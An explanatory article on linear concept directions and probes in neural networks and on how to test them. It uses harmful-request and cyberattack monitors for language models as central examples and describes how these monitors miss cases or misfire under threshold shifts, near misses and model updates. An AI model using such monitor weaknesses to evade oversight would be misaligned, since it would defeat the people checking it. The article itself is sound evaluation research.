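# Do Linear Concept Directions in Neural Networks Detect the Concepts They Are Named For?

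## What is a concept direction, and what counts as detecting a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in stages. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One common tool is the *concept direction*, a vector, or arrow, in the space of those numbers. Researchers compute it from examples and name it after a concept such as "malicious request", "vulnerable code" or "stripes". To detect the concept in a new input, they measure how far the input's numbers lie along the arrow and count the concept as present when the measurement passes a threshold.

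Companies have begun to run detectors of this kind in public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind built to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed the detectors now running in public versions of Gemini. Other researchers use concept directions to explain a model's decisions, such as whether an image classifier relied on stripes when it labelled a picture "zebra". In both cases, people rely on the direction's name being accurate. If a direction called "malicious request" actually tracks alarming vocabulary, the monitor will flag security professionals and miss some malicious users, and any explanation that relies on the direction will be wrong.

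### Activations, layers and tokens

Each layer of a neural network takes the list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, which researchers call the *activation* at that layer for that input. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. The dimension can be very large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 dimensions for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

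Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 activations per layer, and a detector has to reduce these to one number. Kramár and colleagues use activations from a middle layer, and their simplest detector scores each token and averages the scores. Other designs keep only the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens, which helps when a short harmful passage is inside a long text.

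How accurately a concept can be detected also depends on the layer. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested detectors for two concepts at successive layers of small image classifiers. The detector for snakes became more accurate in deeper layers. The detector for "high-low frequencies", meaning a boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, worked best at intermediate layers. A concept direction is therefore specific to one layer of one network and may not work in others.

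### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for treating a direction as a concept is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The intuition goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gave a result close to the embedding of "queen". The hypothesis has since become a standard premise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

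In its plain form, the hypothesis says that an activation is a sum of arrows. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, discusses the formula in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024):

a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one concept, and each x is how strongly that concept is present. In the formula, concepts combine by addition, and changing a concept's intensity changes the length of its vector but not its direction.

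The stretching property makes detection plausible, because it predicts that a stronger presence of the concept gives a higher score. Suppose W₁ has length 1, and take the dot product of the activation with it (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results):

a · W₁ = x₁ + x₂(W₂ · W₁) + x₃(W₃ · W₁) + …

The first term is the intensity of the concept. The remaining terms are interference from whatever else the input contains, and each is zero only if its direction is perpendicular to W₁. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Networks seem to represent more than d concepts, so some interference is normal even where the hypothesis holds perfectly.

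Clear examples of a concept, meaning inputs that competent people would agree contain it, should therefore be the easiest to detect, because their x₁ is large. Near misses, which resemble clear examples in wording or topic but lack the concept, should score low as long as the interference is small. If a detector fires on doubtful cases but misses clear ones, either the concept has no single direction in that network, or the researchers have found a nearby direction and named it after the concept.

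Lee and colleagues argue that most uses of the hypothesis are too loose to test. No counterexample could refute the statement that *some* concepts are linear, and there are already several counterexamples to the statement that all of them are. They propose stating the claim for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time. The concept counts as linearly represented there if some linear function of the activation predicts the labels with an average error below a stated tolerance. One case in their survey shows that the result can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of Othello games and then tried to read the board from its activations. They first tried linear detectors for white stones against black stones, which were right 62–75% of the time. On the same network, linear detectors for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

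### From labelled examples to a direction

Given a direction v, the *score* of an input x is the dot product of its activation a(x) with v:

s(x) = v · a(x)

If v has length 1, the score is the length of the activation's projection onto the line through v. The detector *fires* when the score exceeds a threshold t. Most methods for finding v start from a set of positive examples, which have the concept, and a set of negative examples, which don't.

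The simplest recipe is the *difference of means*. Average the activations of the positives, average the activations of the negatives, and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

Whatever the two collections share on average cancels out, so the direction reflects only their differences, including unintended ones. If the positive examples are mostly long texts and the negative ones mostly short, the direction also reflects length.

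The result is an estimate, and another sample of examples would give a slightly different arrow. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how different. Take n examples per class in d dimensions, and let ρ be the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation within a class along one dimension. Split the sample in half and compute a direction from each half. The cosine between the two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they stand at right angles) is on average about

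1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Varshney compared 256 harmful requests with 256 harmless instructions on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1,536 dimensions. Directions computed from two halves of the data had cosines between 0.979 and 0.994, depending on the layer, so a few hundred examples are evidently enough to estimate a direction consistently. This agreement rules out only sampling noise, because if the whole collection is biased, both halves share the bias and will agree on the same wrong direction.

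A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that takes activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers at many points in a network, which take readings without changing the thing they measure. The usual choice today is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability that the concept is present:

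p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a(x) + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the sum of −log p(x) over the positive examples and −log(1 − p(x)) over the negative examples, usually with an added term that penalises large weights. The weight vector w then serves as the concept direction. Since p increases with the score w · a(x), a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score. For example, p = 0.5 corresponds to a score of −b.

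An accurate probe is weaker evidence that a network has learned a concept than it may seem. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot add information about the input and can only rearrange what it receives from the previous layer. For example, a printout of an image file's raw data holds more information than a picture of a lion, but only the picture would warn a person in time. A probe measures how well a weighted sum can read the rearranged information. In ResNet-50, the error of their probes on the network's own task of classifying photographs fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. But layers can make probes more accurate even without training. On images of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

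The *concept activation vector* (CAV) comes from image classification. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures that show a concept, only 30 in some experiments, and a set of random pictures. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface of activations a where w · a + b = 0, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the concept's side. For any linear classifier this is the weight vector w, so the direction of a logistic-regression probe is also a CAV, and *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) defines CAVs this way. Many others compute them with a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

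When do the recipes agree? Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a difference of means, which made the computation up to 63.6 times faster, and worked out the conditions under which the answer stays the same. The starting point is Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classifier whose direction is

Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

where Σ describes how the examples spread out within each class. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds that spread equally in every direction, Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of the vector, and the discriminant points the same way as the difference of means. In spaces with many more dimensions than examples, the support vector machine tends to the same solution. The assumptions are strong, as Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge, although in their experiments the fast version gave similar results. Where examples spread much further in some directions than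 in others, the recipes can part ways, and the small example below is such a case.

These procedures give no visible sign when they fail. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard any concept whose results are inconsistent. According to Walker, a vector deserves its name only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from the others and the concept's examples are similar enough for a single vector to capture most of the concept's meaning. Researchers check this similarity less often than they check the boundary.

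### Directions found without labels

Researchers can also collect directions first and name them afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer language model with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few arrows out of a large stock:

a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant, the d's are the learned arrows, and for any one input nearly all the f's are zero. SAE training uses no concept labels. An arrow together with its value f is a *feature*, and usually a person or a language model describes it later by examining inputs on which f is high. In the simplest design, f is a score minus a built-in threshold, with negative results set to zero, so every SAE feature is already a detector.

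### What the scores are for

The main practical use of these detectors is monitoring language models. A model computes its activations anyway, so a detector that reads them adds little more computation than a dot product per token, while having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the system. Kramár and colleagues report that their best detectors, which are small nonlinear networks rather than single directions, performed about as well as full language models as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because these are hard to detect, since attackers' requests look much like the everyday requests of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions. They also found that detectors trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

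For explanation, the direction serves as a way to question the network about its own output. Let h be the value that an image classifier computes for "zebra", as a function of the activation at some layer, and let v be the CAV for stripes. Kim and colleagues calculate

∇h · v

which is the rate at which the zebra value rises as the activation moves a little way along the stripes arrow. Their summary figure is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. They used the same method to compare a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with the judgement of a medical expert. If the stripes arrow had picked up grassland along with stripes, the method would credit stripes with the influence of grass.

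Lee and colleagues separate two questions: whether information about a concept is linearly readable in an activation, and whether the rest of the network uses that information to compute the output. A monitor only requires the information to be readable, but an explanation also requires the network to use it. Both fail if the direction responds to something other than the concept it is named for.

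### Ranking, firing and not firing

Researchers who say that a direction "detects" a concept may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that inputs with the concept tend to score higher than inputs without it. The standard measure of this ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC involves no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't measure how they would perform at the threshold used in practice. A direction also ranks inputs even when none of them contain the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their closeness to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because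 executives wear them. This shows a sensible association, but not that the direction can distinguish a picture of a chief executive from a picture of a suit.

A monitor has to make decisions, so its users need to know whether it fires on clear examples at the threshold they have fixed. *Recall* measures this as the share of true examples on which the detector fires. A high AUROC does not guarantee high recall. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe for harmful prompts on the language model Mistral-7B and chose a threshold at which about 1% of harmless prompts would trigger it. On one dataset the probe ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.917, which many papers would count as a success. But its recall was 0.396, so it missed about six in ten harmful prompts.

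The most demanding claim is that the detector does not fire on near misses. The *false-positive rate* is the share of examples without the concept that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends heavily on which examples are tested. A direction for malicious requests can have a rate of 1% on recipes and holiday plans but a far higher rate on questions from computer security students. Kramár and colleagues use separate test sets for ordinary harmless traffic and for near misses, or "hard negatives".

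Research groups use different terms. Anthropic uses "sensitivity" for the likelihood that a feature fires when the concept is present, which is recall, and "specificity" for the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature fires. In medical statistics, specificity instead means the share of negatives on which a test does not fire. Anthropic's researchers found specificity in Anthropic's sense easier to evaluate than sensitivity, because they could look at the texts on which a feature fires, whereas measuring sensitivity requires finding the texts on which it should have fired.

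### A worked example

A network with two-dimensional activations can show how the claims differ. Suppose three inputs with the concept have the activations (3,1), (4,2) and (5,3), and three inputs without it have (0,1), (1,2) and (2,3). The averages are (4,2) and (1,2). Their difference is (3,0), or (1,0) after rescaling to length 1, so an input's score is the first coordinate of its activation. The inputs with the concept score 3, 4 and 5, and those without it score 0, 1 and 2. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two average scores, separates the groups perfectly.

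A change in the prompt format or an update to the model might lower every score by 2 on new data. The positives would then score 1, 2 and 3, and the negatives −2, −1 and 0. Every positive still scores higher than every negative, so AUROC is still 1.0, but only one positive clears the threshold, so recall drops to one in three. The table also shows a shift in the opposite direction and a near miss with the activation (3.5, 2).

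| Data | Positives' scores | Negatives' scores | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score 2 lower | 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score 2 higher | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Original plus one near miss | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3.5 | 0.92 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Moving the threshold by 2 fixes the shifted rows. No threshold along this direction fixes the near miss, because any threshold that excludes its score of 3.5 also excludes the positive that scores 3. Yet AUROC falls only to 0.92, since only one of the twelve positive-negative pairs is in the wrong order. If the test set contains no near misses, AUROC stays at 1.0 and the problem remains hidden.

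The same six points also show that the recipes can give different directions. Within each class the points lie along a diagonal, so they are spread much more in some directions than in others. Because of this, a support vector machine returns a CAV proportional to (1,−1), which is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. With (1,−1) as the detector, every positive scores 2 and every negative scores −1, with the boundary at 0.5. How a shift in the activations affects a detector depends on how much of the shift lies along the detector's direction. If every activation moves by (−2,0), the positives drop to 0 and this detector misses all three. If every activation moves by (−2,−2), its scores do not change, while the difference of means again misses two of the three positives.

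### Shifted scores in practice

A *distribution shift* is a difference in kind between the data a detector learned from and the data it is applied to. Such shifts occur even in modest experiments. Konz and colleagues first took their concept examples from a public collection of annotated images, but stopped using it because the resulting probes did not work well on arbitrary photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the networks they were studying.

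Varshney uses artificial scores with known correct answers to separate two kinds of damage. When every score shifted by the same amount, AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the signal shrank relative to the noise, AUROC changed by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. Because Varshney created the damage artificially, the experiment does not measure how often either kind occurs in practice.

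Shire and Kim trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a public language model, then applied each probe to the next version with its threshold unchanged. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that set off the probe) at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% between the base version of Mistral-7B and the version trained to follow instructions. The one large fall came between two successive instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B, where recall also fell from 0.738 to 0.365 and AUROC went from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

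Some of this movement may come from how the experiment presented its prompts. Eight of the ten large increases belong to a first group of comparisons, in which instruction-trained models received raw text without their usual chat formatting. In a second group, which used that formatting, only three of nine comparisons showed a large change in either direction. For the first group, Shire and Kim also tested the simple repair of running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine cases, but it does not restore the recall the probe had before the update.

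## How can a concept detector be tested?

Resetting a threshold helps only if the direction tracks the right concept. To check this, researchers either test the detector on new inputs with known labels or compare it with a detector that has no connection to the concept, such as a random vector or a probe trained on scrambled labels. Each test rules out one kind of mistake, but a detector can pass several and still respond to something other than the concept it is named for.

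### Held-out clear examples

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is very weak evidence that it detects the concept. When a layer has more dimensions than there are training examples, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, each with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't. All 148 probes classified every training picture correctly. Their average accuracy on new pictures was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

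Researchers test a detector on held-out examples, which are not used in training. If it misses clear examples of the concept at the threshold used in practice, it does not detect the concept. Success supports only the conclusion that the direction has picked up something that accompanies the concept in this collection of examples.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can detect a concept using only the things that tend to appear with it. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures without horses in which it wrongly detected one. They then trained a second probe to separate those pictures from other pictures without horses, so none of its training examples contained a labelled horse. Across the 148 concepts, probes of this second kind identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, only seven percentage points below the ordinary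 probes. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity arises because the first probe's errors determined the second probe's training pictures, but this selection does not explain the second probe's accuracy as easily. Images generated to produce a high score on the "car" direction contained road and vegetation. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

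A finer test varies how much of the concept is present. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses artificial paragraphs in which k out of n sentences express the concept, and checks whether the score rises with k, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. But anything that regularly occurs in the same sentences as the concept will also increase with k, so this test, like the simpler one, can't distinguish a detector of the concept from a detector of something that occurs with it.

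A concept detector inside a larger system should be tested separately, because the system can perform well even when the detector fails. A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first scores a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone. When both parts train together, the concept scores can carry other information that helps with the answer. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) showed this with artificial pictures of coloured shapes in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. As they reduced the weight that training gave to labelling the concepts correctly, the models remained almost perfect at the final task, but agreement between the concept scores and the true concepts fell to chance.

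One proposed test swaps concept detectors between independently trained models. Researchers connect the concept detector from one model to the part of another that produces answers. If both detectors track the named concepts, accuracy should change little. In the models with weak concept training, accuracy fell to chance after the swap. On photographs of 200 bird species, with full training on 112 labelled attributes, the swap lowered the standard models' accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points. The test can't expose a shortcut that every detector shares. For example, if wings always appear against a blue background in the training pictures, all the wing detectors may rely on the background.

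### Near misses and data from another source

Near misses, which resemble examples of a concept but lack it, show whether a detector also responds to inputs it should ignore. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors for harmful requests on 70 harmless requests that shared their topics with harmful ones. At thresholds set on other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests. A group of reference detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of the 70, and other classifiers that blocked fewer harmless requests missed many harmful ones. A low rate of false blocking on another benchmark had not predicted the false blocking on these requests.

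Since near misses are harder than most ordinary inputs, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating the false-alarm rate from typical traffic, while still including harmless cases that share surface features with attacks. A near-miss test can also miss confusions that the testers didn't think of. For example, if the direction partly tracks length, pairs of equal length will not reveal it. Wrongly labelled pairs can also make the detector look better or worse than it is.

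Testing a detector on data from another source can reveal confusions that nobody thought to test for. Examples from one collection tend to be similar in format, length and subject, and a random split leaves those similarities in both the training and test sets. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set its threshold so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts. The probe for the language model Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot.

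A result like this doesn't identify the cause. The direction may track something more common in real users' prompts, or the scores may have shifted together, in which case AUROC would stay the same. Success on a second source is good evidence, but a direction for bluntness will also do well on both sources if both phrase their harmful examples as blunt commands and their harmless ones as polite questions.

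### Random directions

A researcher can also test whether a random direction would do as well. The usual method is to draw each coordinate of a vector from a bell curve, rescale the vector to length 1, and use it to score the same test inputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this control to directions meant to distinguish evaluations of a model from its ordinary use. The test set had 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Over ten repetitions, random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, compared with 0.7 or more for the trained directions.

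Over many draws, random directions average an AUROC of 0.5 on every dataset, because a draw is as likely to produce any vector as its reverse, and reversing a direction changes an AUROC of A into 1 − A. The informative figure is the spread between draws, which was narrow enough here that a random direction would be very unlikely to reach 0.7.

Even so, random directions are easy to beat. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions (*Geometric Evolution Maps*, 2026). In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is therefore about 1/64, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction carries the concept, and also to the directions for length, topic and writing style. MASK and WildChat differ in many ways besides one being a test, and a direction that tracked any of those differences could have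 beaten the random directions just as clearly. The number of random directions also matters. A trained direction that beats all of ten random ones has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

In the shuffled-label test, the researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, leaves the activations unchanged, and trains a new probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this probe against the true labels. The probe should do no better than guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a similar control on small models that track parity, or whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on the true labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while the average accuracy of those trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

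If a probe trained on shuffled labels does well, something is wrong with the experiment. The test set may overlap with the training set, or one label may be so common that always guessing it scores well. If the shuffled probe fails, as it should, the real labels have some relationship to the activations, but the test can't identify which. Suppose a probe named "stripes" responds to grass. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to grass as thoroughly as their link to stripes, so the probe passes.

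Shuffling also cannot measure how much memorising contributed to the real probe's accuracy. When every example gets its own random label, there is no pattern to carry over to new examples, so even a probe that memorised the whole training set would score at chance on held-out data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to measure the contribution of memorising.

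Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for a word and assigns the word one of 45 grammatical tags. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe could score well here without any grammatical information. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) puts it, the probe might simply learn that "walk" goes with "verb", using the activation only to work out which word it is looking at. The control task isolates this ability:

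1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the text, giving every occurrence of a word the same random tag, whatever the word's role in the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the new labels.
4. Test it on held-out sentences. The probe can tag a familiar word correctly by remembering its arbitrary tag, and an unfamiliar word only by luck.
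5. Subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*.

The results, in percent, show how little the raw accuracy conveys:

| Probe | Activations from | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small nonlinear network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
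| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe was the most accurate of the four, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. On a second task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a nonlinear probe did better with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%), so its accuracy provides no evidence that ELMo represents these dependencies. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this was because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

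*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language to serve as a fair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in a control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. When its probes read a model with random weights, their control accuracy fell substantially. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this second objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on arbitrary tags from one layer and 65.2% from the next, so selectivity is best read as a property of a probe and a layer together.

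A more serious limit is that high selectivity is only a sign that the network encodes something that predicts the labels, which may not be the concept the probe is named for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, instead treats it as a sign that the network encodes the target property itself. But a "malicious request" probe that actually responds to alarming vocabulary would also be highly selective, because activations contain information about vocabulary and none about arbitrary labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires a second control alongside random labels, the strongest classifier that uses only the surface text.

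### Looking at the top-scoring inputs

Researchers often check a direction by reading the inputs that score highest on it. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a careful version of this test to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For each concept, such as "knife" or "gasoline", a language model wrote robot instructions that mentioned it. The concept's direction was the line along which the activations on these instructions varied most.

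Wen and colleagues tested each direction on held-out episodes. They expressed each episode's activation as a weighted sum of a few concept directions, then ranked the episodes by the size of the weight on the direction being tested. Two of the researchers judged whether the ten highest-ranked episodes involved the concept. The share of those ten that did is called *Precision@10*. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions and with the learned directions after shuffling their names, so that episodes retrieved by the "cup" direction might be checked for knives.

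| Concept | Learned direction | Random direction | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Knife | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Child | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Average of all seven concepts | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The comparison with shuffled names is more informative. Any direction learned from robot instructions might favour busy household scenes, but the "knife" direction retrieved knives far more often than directions for other things did. This is real evidence that the names fit, at least for the strongest responses. The details leave some doubt about precision. Wen and colleagues describe one list of ten per concept, which can only produce multiples of 0.1, so figures such as 0.93 must average over several lists. They also ranked episodes by the size of the weight and ignored its sign, so an episode with a large weight of the wrong sign would count as a strong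 response, whereas a detector with a threshold would treat it as the opposite.

Precision@10 doesn't measure how many examples a direction misses. Suppose the held-out set has 200 episodes with knives, and nine of the ten highest-scoring episodes are among them. The other 191 might come next in the ranking or at the bottom, and Precision@10 would be 0.9 either way. A direction that responded only to large kitchen knives in someone's hand could score 1.0 while missing every pocket knife. To find the misses, a researcher has to collect examples of the concept without regard to their scores. Reading a random sample of low-scoring inputs rarely works for an uncommon concept. If one input in 10,000 contains it, a person would have to read about 10,000 inputs to find one example.

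### Names that are too generic or too specific

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the measures that researchers use to decide whether a name fits a unit, which can be any part of a network that produces one number per input, including a neuron, a concept direction or an SAE feature. Its first example is a unit that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. The table scores four possible names for it. *Precision* is the share of inputs the unit fires on that fit the name, and *intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the name and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do either.

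| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Animal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The name "animal" is too generic because a monitor with that name would miss the bear, and "dog" is too specific because the monitor would raise a false alarm at the cat. Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will be active. People are commonly asked whether the top-scoring inputs fit a description, but this measures only precision in the sense used here, so it favours names that are too generic.

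Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for measures. The *Missing Labels Test* starts with the correct labels for a unit and randomly removes half of the positive ones, which imitates a name that is too specific. The *Extra Labels Test* randomly adds positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too generic. Both changes make the labels worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test. They applied 18 measures to vision and language models in eight settings, and repeated the tests on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

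| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC, ranking inputs by the unit's activation | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are. Cosine similarity and one version of the area under the precision–recall curve also passed. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top-scoring and random inputs, because the top-scoring half biases it towards precision. Such mixtures are a common way to save labelling effort.

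AUROC's failure is the most relevant here because so many papers on concept directions report it. Suppose a supposed dog detector fires equally on 20 of 10,000 inputs, which are the only ten dogs in the set and ten other pets. Each dog scores above 9,980 of the 9,990 other inputs and ties with the remaining ten. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.9995, yet half of the detector's alarms are false. These ten errors barely lower the AUROC because they are averaged with thousands of easy negatives.

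Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. When a concept is present in a large share of inputs, the flawed measures can usually identify a bad name. In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on units whose function they knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct names above incorrect ones, where 1.0 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, compared with 0.76 for AUROC and 0.67 for precision alone.

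### Rare concepts and false alarms

For a monitor, rarity has a direct cost. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 messages are malicious, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It fires on 90 of the malicious messages. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. A person who reviews the alarms will find that fewer than one in a hundred is genuine. The proportion improves only when the false-positive rate is far lower:

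| False-positive rate | Malicious messages caught | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

AUROC would not indicate this reviewer's workload. It averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the rates below 1%, where a monitor of rare events has to operate, make up only a hundredth of that range. For example, two detectors might rank the same million messages differently. The first places 1% of the harmless messages above every malicious one and the other 99% below. Its AUROC is 0.99, but the reviewer must read 9,999 false alarms before reaching anything malicious. The second places 90 malicious messages above everything else and scatters the other ten at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but its first 90 alarms are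 all genuine.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss many cases at a fixed threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine activations with the visible text. Their AUROC was 0.957 on a dataset of high-stakes conversations and 0.935 on a dataset of requests that a model might refuse. At thresholds designed to allow 5% false alarms, they caught only 64% of the true cases in the first dataset and 72% in the second. In a third experiment, on an AI agent that uses software tools, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the same setting. This last result is tentative, because Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases for a firm result.

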